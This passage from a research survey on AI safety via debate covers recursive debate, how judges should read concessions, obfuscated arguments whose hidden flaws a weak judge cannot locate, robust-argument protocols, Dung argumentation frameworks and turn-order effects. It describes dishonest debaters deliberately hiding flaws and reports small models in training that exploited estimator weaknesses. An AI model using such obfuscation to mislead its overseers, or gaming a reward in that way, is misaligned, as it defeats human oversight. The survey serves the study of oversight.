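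In the hospital case, the debaters would next take the spring figure, the summer figure and the nurses' reports as given, and argue over whether the round as a whole favours "yes" or "no". A judge who saw only the opponent's facts might reasonably answer "yes". But the round also contains the honest debater's subclaims, including that waits were just as short last summer. The honest debater argues that waits fall every summer, with or without the rule. If the opponent denies this, the debate can recurse again into how waits changed between spring and summer last year, which reduces a dispute about cause and effect to one about two numbers in the hospital's records.

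Recursion works well here because a fact decides the dispute. If the debaters agree on all the facts and differ only on how much weight each deserves, recursing into the inference produces another argument about weight, with its own meta-debate question. Eventually the judge has to weigh the evidence, which recursion was meant to make unnecessary.

### What a concession tells the judge

A debate can end before reaching the depth limit if the debaters concede every objection. The judge then has to interpret both the concessions and the lack of objections to the remaining claims. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted each conceded objection if the debaters had argued over it, and that no other claim was open to an obvious objection they would probably have accepted.

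Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this was the wrong way to update, and explained why using the example of a dishonest debater who has a 10% chance of winning. This debater has good reason to raise any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. The honest debater should challenge the objection only if doing so gives a better chance of winning than conceding.

Suppose the objection would succeed 30% of the time, so challenging it gives the honest debater a 70% chance of winning the debate. If conceding only lowers the debater's chance from 90% to 85%, the debater should concede. The judge, following the instructions, then believes the objection is probably valid, although it had only a 30% chance of succeeding. With these numbers, the judge can safely infer from the concession only that the objection had more than a 15% chance.

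The instruction also changes when debaters concede. If judges treat concessions as admissions, conceding might leave the honest debater with a 60% chance of winning instead of 85%. Challenging is then the better choice, and the honest debater will concede only objections with more than a 40% chance of success. What judges should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, which in turn depends on what debaters expect judges to infer. Barnes and colleagues recognised this circularity but had no solution to it.

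Silence is just as hard to interpret. By the same reasoning, an honest debater with a 90% chance of winning should keep quiet about a claim even if its objection would succeed 80% of the time. If it did object, the opponent would challenge the objection, since that would raise the opponent's chance of winning from 10% to 20%. But if the debater keeps quiet, the judge would assume that nobody had a good objection to a claim that is probably wrong. Debaters may also stay silent because of the 250-character limit, which three or four objections fill.

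Judges were also supposed to assume that one debater never lies or misleads, so they could accept anything both debaters agreed on. In training, both debaters may be copies of a model that is wrong or dishonest about the same thing, which would leave them no dispute to recurse into. Barnes and colleagues argued that honesty would still be the best strategy as long as it beat every dishonest strategy more than half the time. They were less sure about training, where a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a model little reason to become somewhat more honest. Elasky and colleagues avoid the assumption by having the judge give a separate verdict on each debater, so the judge can find both wrong. In one transcript, the judge marked both incorrect with 95% confidence.

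### Experiments with language models

Most published experiments with language models do not recurse in this sense. Carro and colleagues had debaters argue over the same two statements for three rounds and forbade them to concede. Kenton and colleagues compared three fixed sequences: a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and a reply. Arcadia Alignment also used proposals, critiques and rebuttals. A critic in such a debate can pick out one bad step, and the reply may stick to it, but no rule requires this and the verdict doesn't depend on that step alone. The closest method in large-scale training that Li and colleagues mention is one for mathematics, which goes one level down by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism.

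Guan and Hou (2026) report an exception in *When Debate Fails*. They trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The top claim was that a given answer is correct. At each step, one copy, the prover, split the current claim into subclaims. A second copy, the estimator, estimated the probability that each subclaim was true. The prover then chose one subclaim for the next step. A much more capable model checked the last claim several times, and the majority verdict decided the result.

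Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three complete debates per question. It pushed the estimator's probabilities closer to the checker's verdicts and rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers. The method consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into behaviour that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou also set up a more traditional recursive debate for comparison, in which a challenger picks the subclaim it rates most likely to be flawed.

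Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size does not fully explain the failures, because the failures correspond to theoretical assumptions that training violated. The argument is reasonable, but the debaters were very weak. In test debates without any training, the estimator sometimes appeared to have perfect scores because it had failed to give a valid probability. The checker was also far stronger than the debaters, whereas debate is meant for cases in which the judge is weaker. The experiment shows that recursive rules alone do not make small models honest, but it provides much less evidence about what capable debaters would do with a weak judge.

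Cost may be part of the reason for the shortage of such experiments. Even Arcadia Alignment's method, which selects among sampled turns instead of training a model, becomes expensive as debates get longer. Sampling 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each and 20 rebuttals to each critique takes about 52,500 model calls and costs $500 per question. One more turn with 20 alternatives would take about a million calls and cost $10,000 at the same price per call. A debate with five recursive rounds has far more turns than that. Training avoids this growth because it doesn't have to play out every combination of moves. Arcadia Alignment says it is particularly interested in testing protocols that reward debaters for recursively splitting problems into simpler subclaims.

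## When the flaw in a large argument cannot be found

An honest debater who can see which subclaim is false can steer a recursive debate towards it, but often the debater may know only that the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when a few flawed steps make it invalid, it is too large for an aimless search to find them, and neither debater knows where they are. The honest debater can then say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

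Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge. Quick tests show it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. The opponent claims the number is prime and gives two supporting claims: no factor is smaller than some number X, and none is larger. At least one of these is false. If the honest debater could reliably tell which, it could repeat the process on narrower and narrower ranges until it found a factor.

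Barnes and Christiano didn't think this case would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard, so failing to find a mistake in the opponent's argument means very little, whereas a mistake in the proof behind the quick test would be much easier to find. They were more worried about cases where the two arguments look alike.

### Splitting a false claim in two

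A construction from formal logic shows how an opponent can hide a flaw without knowing where it is. Suppose the opponent has to defend a false claim, F. It picks another claim, A, that both debaters consider equally likely to be true or false, and argues:

- (1) A.
- (2) A implies F.

In logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. Since F is false, (2) is false if A is true, and (1) is false if A is false. So exactly one of the two is false, but the honest debater can't tell which.

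The opponent then supports each subclaim in the same way, using two more uncertain claims, B and C:

- (1.1) B implies A.
- (1.2) If B implies A, then A.
- (2.1) C implies (2).
- (2.2) If C implies (2), then (2).

If A is true, (1.1) and (1.2) are both true, because anything implies a true claim. The flaw is therefore under (2), which is false. If C is true, (2.1) is false, because it is an implication from a true claim to a false one. If C is false, (2.1) is true and (2.2) is false. If A is false, the flaw is under (1), and its location there depends on whether B is true.

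| A | B | C | The only false endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | (2.1) |
| True | Either | False | (2.2) |
| False | True | Either | (1.1) |
| False | False | Either | (1.2) |

Each endpoint has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. Another round of splitting doubles the number of endpoints and still leaves exactly one false. After d rounds there are 2^d endpoints, so an honest debater who picks a branch at random each time has a 1/2^d chance of reaching the flaw. That is one in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after twenty. The opponent only has to write out the branch that the debate follows, so over twenty rounds it needs to make only twenty uncertain claims.

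Outside formal logic, Barnes and Christiano's recipe begins with a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and help to support the answer. The opponent argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then supports both claims in the same way. After many repetitions, the opponent is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

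In the hospital debate, the opponent might claim that nurses assessed patients faster after June, and that if they did, waits must have fallen. The comparison with last summer shows that these claims can't both be true. But if the hospital never recorded assessment times, the honest debater doesn't know which one to dispute.

### The physics trees

Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. They published examples about the icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At all the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without reading every claim.

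A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw in the ball argument, and the answer was "not systematically". The trees therefore show that people who know the right answer can write a wrong argument whose flaw is hard to find, but they are weaker evidence that an equally capable opponent would fail to find it given time.

The honest arguments were unwieldy too. Barnes and Christiano's two partial honest trees each had around 30 claims, with less than half of the tree expanded. In the honest tree for the iceberg puzzle, only one branch had reached an endpoint after more than 20 claims. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of those claims, because its writer had not thought enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. The debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

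Small disagreements at the endpoints of these trees, at most about 100% against 96%, can add up to complete disagreement about the conclusion. Suppose an honest argument has 60 independent endpoints, all of which must be true. A debater who gives each endpoint a 96% chance of being true gives the whole argument only a 9% chance. A judge who is 99% sure of each endpoint should be only 55% sure of the conclusion. To be confident in the conclusion, the judge needs to be more than 99% sure of each endpoint, and the endpoints are about physics that the judge doesn't know well.

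### What the judge sees

In one debate, the dishonest debater defends a false answer with an obfuscated argument, and the honest debater says it must contain a mistake somewhere. In another, the honest debater defends a true answer with a long argument, and the dishonest debater says the same about it. In both, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater calls sound and the other calls flawed but can't point to the flaw. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the dishonest one.

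The judge therefore learns almost nothing from checking a few steps. Suppose an argument has 1,024 endpoints and is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one false endpoint. If the judge checks ten at random and finds no mistake, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.2%. After 100 such checks, it is 52.6%. The judge would have to check 911 to be 90% sure. Barnes and Christiano point out that with that much effort available, the debaters could write out their arguments in full and have a model trained to imitate human judgement check everything.

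Researchers looked for features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. An obfuscated argument is not the reason anyone came to believe its conclusion, but honest debaters also have to give arguments that differ from their own reasoning. An expert may reach an answer through intuitions built up over years, and must then either justify those intuitions to a layperson or argue without them. Obfuscated arguments are also long, with many steps that all have to be right, but so were the honest arguments about physics.

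A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about the structure of the opponent's argument, claiming that it is the kind that hides flaws. The reply was that this is "the obvious next step", but that the reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. A physicist who has worked on many similar problems might say that one approach feels messy and another feels cleaner. That feeling may be excellent evidence for the physicist, but a judge who hasn't solved those problems can't check it, and the opponent can say the same about the honest argument. The expert therefore has to be able to explain why the argument looks suspicious.

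The objection is strongest when there is a statable reason for the suspicion, as with factoring. It helps little when the knowledge comes from seeing many examples, which is how language models learn a great deal. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident about far more questions than they could settle with that confidence through an explicit argument that a layperson can follow at every step.

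*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a way for the critic to test whether the opponent could know what it claims. In the factoring case, the critic multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the opponent whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Since the critic knows the answer, it can expose a false one. The test requires the critic to invent problems that it knows the answer to and that the copy can't tell from real ones. But for proof-of-work puzzles, which take long trial and error with a cryptographic function, inventing even one solved example is hard. An answer of "I don't know" counts against the opponent only if the invented problem is about as hard as the original, and the researchers did not know how to make that assumption precise.

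### Arguments that can survive errors

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw were the argument wrong. The argument must therefore be small, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. The random sampling that Li and colleagues propose relies on robust arguments, and whether an argument is robust enough depends on a measure called fractional block sensitivity.

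The debaters first agree on how the answers to subclaims combine, for example that a claim is true if most of its subclaims are. The proposer then splits the claim and says which subclaims are true. Fractional block sensitivity measures how easily errors in those answers could overturn the conclusion. Each subclaim is given a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the subclaims' weights.

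If an error in any one of ten subclaims could overturn the conclusion, each subclaim needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 10. If overturning the conclusion takes errors in at least five of the ten, each needs a weight of only one-fifth and the sensitivity is 2.

The same weights tell the critic how to search. At each level, the debate runs as follows:

1. The proposer splits the current claim and answers every subclaim. The answers must support what the proposer said about the claim itself.
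2. The critic calculates the sensitivity. If it exceeds an agreed limit, ρ, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the debate moves to it.

After d levels, the judge decides the last subclaim, and the proposer wins only if its answer was right.

If the proposer's answer about the current claim is wrong, its wrong answers about the subclaims must have a total weight of at least 1, while all the weights add up to at most ρ. The critic therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong answer. The same is true at each level, so the chance of following wrong answers through all d levels is at least ρ^(-d). The critic can do this without knowing where the flaw is, as long as it understands how the subclaims fit together.

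For example, suppose every claim has 11 subclaims and the majority decides. The proposer defends a false claim by saying that ten of its subclaims are true. At most five can be true, so at least five of the ten answers are wrong, and the critic has at least a one-in-two chance of picking a wrong one. Here ρ is 2. If the proposer argues this way for five levels, the tree has 161,051 endpoints, but the critic has at least a 1-in-32 chance of catching the error in each debate. Running 95 debates gives a 95% chance of catching it.

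The tree from formal logic also has a sensitivity of 2, but with five levels it has only 32 endpoints, so random choice saves no work.

Robust arguments can therefore be much larger than a judge could check in full. But honest proposers whose arguments are correct but fragile also lose. Mathematical proofs, for example, usually fail if a single step fails. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, because an argument that rests on imprecise human judgements at every step should not collapse when one of them is wrong. That is reasonable for evidence about a drug or a triage rule, where several sources can support the same conclusion. It would penalise the honest physics trees, in which one error among many claims could invalidate the whole argument. The proof also assumes that the judge gets the last question right, so it does not protect against a judge who is consistently mistaken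 about some kinds of claims.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts. For a five-level tree with a sensitivity of 2 at every split, any method that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 29 verdicts, even if it has access to the whole tree from the start. Getting past this limit would require something more, such as knowledge of how the judge reaches verdicts. The result doesn't establish how many important questions have robust arguments.

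### Prover-estimator debate and its first test

Li and colleagues' protocol improves on prover-estimator debate. There, the prover pursues a subclaim whose probability it thinks the estimator got wrong, and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If neither can find the flaw, the estimator can spread its doubt over all the subclaims, and the prover gains little by guessing where that doubt is misplaced. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion only slightly.

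*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of an estimator that assigns each subclaim a probability of 90% and should then assign the main claim about 95%. Stability is the same property as low fractional block sensitivity. Without it, the protocol still discourages dishonest arguments but may also reject honest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. Their guarantee holds on average over many questions, whereas Li and colleagues' guarantee covers each question separately.

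Barnes admired the mathematics but replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving that it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her original question was how to tell honest arguments of a certain kind from obfuscated ones, and rejecting both doesn't answer it. She would prefer a protocol that recognises when debaters understand an argument well enough to have spotted a flaw, even if the argument is long and delicate. She also conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

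Guan and Hou tried to train small models on prover-estimator debate, but did not succeed. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days.

In a sample debate after training, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage in question.

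The results fit Guan and Hou's explanation, that training violated the theory's assumptions, but they also fit a simpler one, that the prover was barely trained. Guan and Hou updated it only once every five rounds, so it had at most 20 updates in the 100 rounds they gave the smallest model. That is too little training to show where the incentives would have led it. The debates were also shallow, and the experiment included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. Guan and Hou say that the results do not refute the protocol and that obfuscation remains untested. They suggest training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, and only then training the prover against it.

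Irving thinks the experiments that followed the 2020 work have generally been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would like experiments to use well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to require very high reliability instead of a small but statistically significant gain over a baseline. In the same discussion, the researcher Jacob Pfau suggested a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. Debaters would argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only they could see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau did not know what independent evidence for such a claim would look like.

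## Argument mapping and computational argumentation

Lawyers, philosophers and planners drew arguments as diagrams long before anyone proposed AI debate. In the early twentieth century, the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore developed charts for organising trial evidence. In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the parts of an everyday argument. Horst Rittel's issue-based information systems, from the 1970s, dealt with planning problems in which people disagree even about what the question is. Kialo, a public website, lets users add reasons for or against a claim.

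| | Nodes | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Wigmore chart | Evidence and the facts at issue, with different shapes for testimony and circumstantial evidence | One item supports, explains away or undermines another |
| Toulmin's layout | Claim, data, warrant, backing for the warrant, qualifier ("probably") and exceptions | The data support the claim by way of the warrant |
| Issue-based system | Issues, positions and arguments | A position answers an issue; an argument supports a position or objects to it |
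| Kialo | Claims | Each claim is a pro or a con of the claim above it |

Kialo looks most like the argument trees in AI debate, since every pro or con can have its own pros and cons. But readers can see the whole tree, nobody has to answer an objection, and no rule determines which branch to pursue.

Toulmin's layout is better for finding the weak point in a single inference. In the hospital case, the opponent's data are that waits fell from 94 minutes to 71. The warrant, usually unstated, is that when waits fall right after a new rule, the rule is probably the cause. An exception would be if waits fall every summer anyway. Barnes and Christiano's meta-debate question allows the honest debater to accept the data and attack the warrant.

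Some controlled evidence suggests that learning to map arguments helps people reason. First-year Princeton students who spent a semester diagramming philosophical arguments in a seminar improved more on law-school admission questions than students who did not take it. The researchers did not assign students at random, and the seminar included a lot of practice and feedback, so the diagrams may explain only part of the difference. The benefit also may not extend to debate judges, who would read an unfamiliar map once rather than draw maps for months.

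### Dung's argumentation frameworks

An argument map shows which claims conflict, but not which ones to accept. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) gave a rule for deciding, which formalizes the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best".

An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks). AR is a set of arguments, and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs of them, where (x, y) means that x attacks y. The content of the arguments plays no part in the calculation, which needs only these definitions:

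- A set S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks any member of S.
- An argument x is acceptable with respect to S if, for every argument y that attacks x, some member of S attacks y.
- F(S) is the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to S.
- The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S.

If there are finitely many arguments, starting with the empty set and applying F until the set stops changing gives the grounded extension. The first step adds the arguments that nothing attacks, and each later step adds the arguments that the current set defends.

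Four arguments from the hospital debate give an example:

- a: The triage rule shortened waits, because they fell from 94 minutes to 71 once it began.
- b: Waits fall every summer, and last summer's average was also 71.
- c: Last summer's figure left out the longest waits.
- d: The hospital's own note shows that it counted every wait last summer.

Here b attacks a, c attacks b, and d attacks c.

| Step | Result | Reason |
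|---|---|---|
| F(∅) | {d} | Nothing attacks d |
| F({d}) | {b, d} | Only c attacks b, and d attacks c |
| F({b, d}) | {b, d} | Nothing in the set defends a against b, or c against d |

The grounded extension is {b, d}, which favours the honest debater. Without d it would be {a, c}, which favours the opponent. In the original debate the honest debater had no turn left to present d, so Dung's rule would have led to the same mistake the manager was likely to make.

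The direction of the last attack depends on a judgement, though. Since c and d contradict each other, each could equally be said to attack the other. Every argument would then have an attacker, so F(∅) and the grounded extension would both be empty. Dung also defined preferred extensions, which are conflict-free sets that defend all their members and can't be enlarged without losing one of these properties. There would be two of them, {a, c} and {b, d}, one for each debater's story. Somebody has to decide that a hospital record outweighs a debater's assertion before the calculation can favour either.

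### Dialogue games about one argument

*Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Modgil and Caminada, 2009) describes games for checking the status of one argument when the whole extension isn't needed. A proponent puts forward an argument, then an opponent and the proponent take turns, each attacking the previous move. The opponent may well be the honest player. The proponent may not repeat an argument within a line of play, and whoever moves last wins.

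If the proponent starts with b, the opponent has to reply with c, and the proponent wins with d. If the proponent starts with a, the play runs a, b, c, d and the opponent wins.

Now suppose that c and d attack each other. The proponent again plays b and d, but the opponent can answer d by repeating c, and the proponent may not repeat d. So b loses, which is correct because the grounded extension is empty. If the rules instead stopped the opponent from repeating arguments, the proponent would win, but this would show only that b belongs to some preferred extension, which is a much lower standard.

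The proponent may win a single game only because the opponent attacked in the wrong place, so the proponent needs a winning strategy, with a successful reply to every attack the opponent could choose. In a finite framework, the proponent has such a strategy exactly when the argument belongs to the grounded extension.

These games are the closest precedent for recursive debate. Like a recursive debate, a single game follows only one line of dispute, so the result is informative about the rest of the graph only if both players chose their moves well. The ban on repetition prevents the looping that Barnes and Christiano wanted to discourage with a small penalty. The ban works because every argument in a framework has a fixed identity, whereas a debater writing in ordinary language could repeat an argument in new words.

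A winning strategy can be very long. Caminada's *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* describes a family of frameworks in which the same arguments recur on different branches of the strategy, so with 40 arguments the strategy has 4,093 moves. He also describes a game in which the players settle each argument only once. For example, the proponent says that b has to hold, the opponent says that c can't be ruled out, and the proponent says that d has to hold. Nothing attacks d, so the opponent must concede d, withdraw c and concede b. For the framework with 40 arguments, one discussion of 80 moves is enough.

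This saving relies on an opponent who concedes when the rules require it. In a framework, anyone can look up whether an argument has attackers left, but in a debate, a dishonest debater can always claim to have another objection.

### A given graph and a revealed one

Argumentation theorists usually start with the argument graph and compute which arguments to accept, whereas the rules of AI debate have to make the debaters reveal the graph. Modgil and Caminada advise programmers not to implement their games with two players, except for teaching, because one procedure can examine both sides, but AI debate relies on the second player as the safeguard.

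An argument without attackers always belongs to the grounded extension. In a debate, however, a claim may go unchallenged because the honest debater ran out of characters or couldn't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The judge also has to decide whether the debate's last claim is true, a step with no counterpart in Dung's calculation.

*Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) analyses a game that is closer to AI debate. The players have some knowledge in common and some that is private, and at each turn a player chooses which private rules to reveal in order to prove its side of the question. Choosing well is NP-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The audience still has less to do than in a debate, because logic determines what follows from the revealed rules and nobody has to judge whether a rule is true.

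There is little sign that any of this work shaped AI debate. Irving and colleagues built on complexity theory and on programs that learned Go and chess through self-play. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey write that the extensive literature on Dung's frameworks "seems less relevant" to their model of debate. Their remark is fair about the calculation of extensions, but less so about the earlier dialogue games, whose rules on repetition and concession deal with problems that the OpenAI team ran into in 2020.

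### If every bad argument has an answer

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, AI safety researcher Abram Demski makes a case for debate that comes close to Dung's idea of defending an argument. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones and combining the answers. For debate, it is enough that a suitable tree of subquestions exists, that a person could check each part, and that the debaters can find the tree. To justify debate without this hypothesis, Demski assumes instead that every bad argument has a defeater, an explanation that would show a person what is wrong with it. A bad defeater is itself a bad argument, so it has a defeater too.

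In his example, someone asks how to spend $100 they have found. One AI suggests a kitten. A second objects that the person may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the office colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts, and the second concedes. After each turn, the judge assesses the new statement as if nobody will refute it. A convincing defeater earns one point and takes two from the other debater, while conceding loses no points. Both AIs finish on minus one.

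The penalty for a refuted lie has to be larger than the reward for a convincing argument. Suppose the reward is one point and the penalty is two. Suppose also that the debate ends with probability p after each turn, and that the other debater refutes any lie it has the chance to answer. A convincing lie then scores 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. This is negative if p is below one half, so a debater with nothing honest to say should concede. If the penalty were only one point, the lie would score p on average, which is always positive.

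Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that Demski's assumption brings factored cognition back. If debaters can always find a defeater, their moves form a tree of subquestions: what is the best objection to the answer, does it succeed, and what is the best reply to it? Demski answered that the judge can't check whether an objection is the best one and has to trust that it is. He added that a true answer may have no argument in its favour. For example, Plato may have eaten fish two days before he met Socrates, but no debate could establish it. Shah eventually agreed that the assumption did not seem to imply factored cognition.

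Shah's point about honest arguments was more serious. If a clever enough debater can also find a convincing reply to honest arguments, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy. The first debater might lie, and the second might concede for fear that the first would convincingly answer an honest objection. Dung's theory has the same limit, since the grounded extension is empty whenever every argument has an attacker.

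Demski conceded that the benefit he claimed for his scoring rule needed "some pretty weird assumptions". He preferred to assume that convincing replies to honest arguments exist but are harder to find than convincing ones to lies, which is close to Irving and colleagues' original claim about refuting lies. Under his scores, an honest objection is worth making only if the chance of a convincing reply is below 50%. That chance probably varies a lot between subjects, and his argument includes no way to estimate it in advance.

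### Language models that build and use argument graphs

Language models can now produce the argument graphs that Dung's theory assumes as input. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) had models construct argumentation frameworks about a claim, then used formal reasoning to decide whether to accept it. Anyone who disagrees with the result can see which argument produced it and contest that argument. But *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) notes that such work does not have several models argue against each other. There is therefore no opposing model to point out attacks that the first one omitted.

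*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts arguments from the text of a debate, links them by attack and support, and gives each a starting strength according to how plausible it is in context. The system then calculates final strengths by passing the effects of attacks and supports through the graph. Anyone can inspect the calculation, but errors in the extraction carry through to the result. If a model missed the attack of d on c in the hospital debate, the grounded extension would change from {b, d} to {a, c, d}, and the answer would change from "no" to "yes".

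In *Rashomon Memory* (2026), AI agents with different perspectives propose what to retrieve from a shared history and attack each other's proposals. Software computes the grounded extension of the resulting graph. If all the proposals survive, the system combines them, and if only some do, it uses those. In one case, the risk-management agent's proposal is unattacked and is the only one to survive. If the extension is empty, the system reports the disagreement, which a debate judge who has to name a winner can't do.

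*Elenchus* (2026) discusses AI safety via debate directly, but gives the human a different role. A language model challenges a person's position, and the person decides which inferences hold. This produces a structured record of the position and the dialogue behind it, so there is no verdict to use as a training reward.

Debate can also help to build the graph. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) uses debate to label the relations between parts of an argument. An earlier system with a proponent, an opponent and a judge sorted text into claims and premises more accurately than any single-model method that needed no training. It helped most where the wording was misleading. However, *From Argument Components to Graphs* cites research that separated the effect of discussion in multi-agent debate from that of the majority vote that usually follows, and found that voting alone accounted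 for most of the improvement. A fair test of a debating system would therefore compare it with a majority vote among several copies of the same model.

A judge who reads an ordinary transcript has to work out the links between arguments unaided. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) tests whether language models can do this. The researchers take debates in which people have already marked the attacks and supports, remove the marks, and present the arguments as a numbered list in their original order. They then compare the models' judgements with those that argumentation theory derives from the hidden links. Agreement would mean that a model can follow the links between arguments, but not that it can tell whether a piece of evidence, such as a hospital's note, is genuine.

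## Simultaneous and sequential turns

In Dung's frameworks, an argument goes unanswered only if no remaining argument could attack it. In a debate with a fixed number of turns, a claim can also go unanswered because the other side has no turns left, as happened to the honest debater in the hospital case. The last-mover advantage is the gain from making a final statement that the other side can't answer. Which debater gets it depends on the schedule of turns.

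### Three schedules

In the original 2018 game, the debaters alternate statements, a schedule that researchers also call sequential. If Alice speaks first and each debater has three turns, Bob can answer all three of Alice's statements, but Alice can answer only Bob's first two.

In simultaneous rounds, each debater writes a statement without seeing the other's statement for that round, but can respond to anything from earlier rounds. With three rounds, each debater can answer the other's first two statements but not the third. The judge still reads the statements one after the other, and in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Alice's statement always came first.

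When a critique follows a proposal, the debaters have different jobs. In the shortest version, the judge decides right after the critique. A third turn gives the proposer a rebuttal, and a fourth lets the critic answer it.

| Schedule | Order of turns | What nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating statements | Alice, Bob, Alice, Bob | Bob's last statement |
| Simultaneous rounds | Alice and Bob, then Alice and Bob | Both last statements |
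| Proposal and critique, two turns | Proposer, critic | The critique |
| The same with a rebuttal | Proposer, critic, proposer | The rebuttal |
| The same with four turns | Proposer, critic, proposer, critic | The critic's last statement |

Protocols can mix sequential and simultaneous turns. In Elasky and colleagues' protocol, the proposer writes a solution, the critic decides whether to agree with it, and two rounds of simultaneous speeches follow.

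### One critique, with and without a reply

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5. The proposer counts 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, subtracts 10 for the multiples of both, and correctly answers 60. The critic, who earns a reward if the judge rejects the solution, writes that those 10 numbers plainly meet the condition, so the proposer was wrong to remove them and the answer is 70.

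If the debate ends there, a hurried judge may well agree with the critique, because the 10 numbers do meet the condition and the judge has to notice without help that the proposer had counted them twice. If the proposer can reply, it explains that 10, 20 and the others are on both lists, so subtracting them once leaves each counted once. The judge can check this with a single number and see that the critique fails.

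If the proposer had answered 70, the critic would have pointed out the double counting, and no honest reply could have defended the solution. A reply therefore weakens a false critique more than a true one, which is the main reason to allow it. But with a fourth turn, the critic could write that the proposer has just admitted to counting 10 numbers twice. That would also be misleading, and the proposer couldn't respond.

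### Why the 2020 rules were symmetrical

OpenAI's team replaced alternating statements with a format in which both debaters argued and objected simultaneously, partly because opponents had controlled the framing. Barnes and colleagues were also concerned that moving first or last might give one side an advantage. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, worried that attacking an argument might be harder than defending one, a known problem in competitive policy debate.

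Both sides presented a case. If only one had, the result might have depended on which role the honest debater got. The two sides gave their arguments simultaneously, so neither could tailor its case to the other's. They also made their objections simultaneously, so neither could wait to see how the other would attack.

Debaters could reply only in the next round. At the depth limit there was no next round, so the judge received both sides' final objections unanswered. These rules gave both debaters a last word, but the team did not report a comparison with alternating turns.

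### Do judges favour the second speaker?

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested both turn styles with language models as debaters and judges. Their debates had three rounds by default, with up to 150 words per turn, and used 128 questions from each of nine datasets. They found no significant difference in judge accuracy between the styles and concluded that the asymmetry of sequential turns was unimportant. The test could have missed a modest effect. If judges are right about 75% of the time, a gap of ten percentage points on one dataset, or three points across all nine, could arise by chance.

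Average accuracy can also hide a last-mover advantage. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time with simultaneous turns. With alternating turns, they are right 85% of the time when the honest debater speaks second and 65% when it speaks first. If the honest debater speaks second in half the debates, average accuracy is still 75%. Kenton and colleagues randomised which answer came first, so any such effects would largely have cancelled out, but they wouldn't in a protocol where the critic always speaks last.

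A more direct measure is how often the second speaker wins. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four language models debate each other on 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with a weaker model as judge. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates. If speaking second gave no advantage, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and rarely more than 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance would explain.

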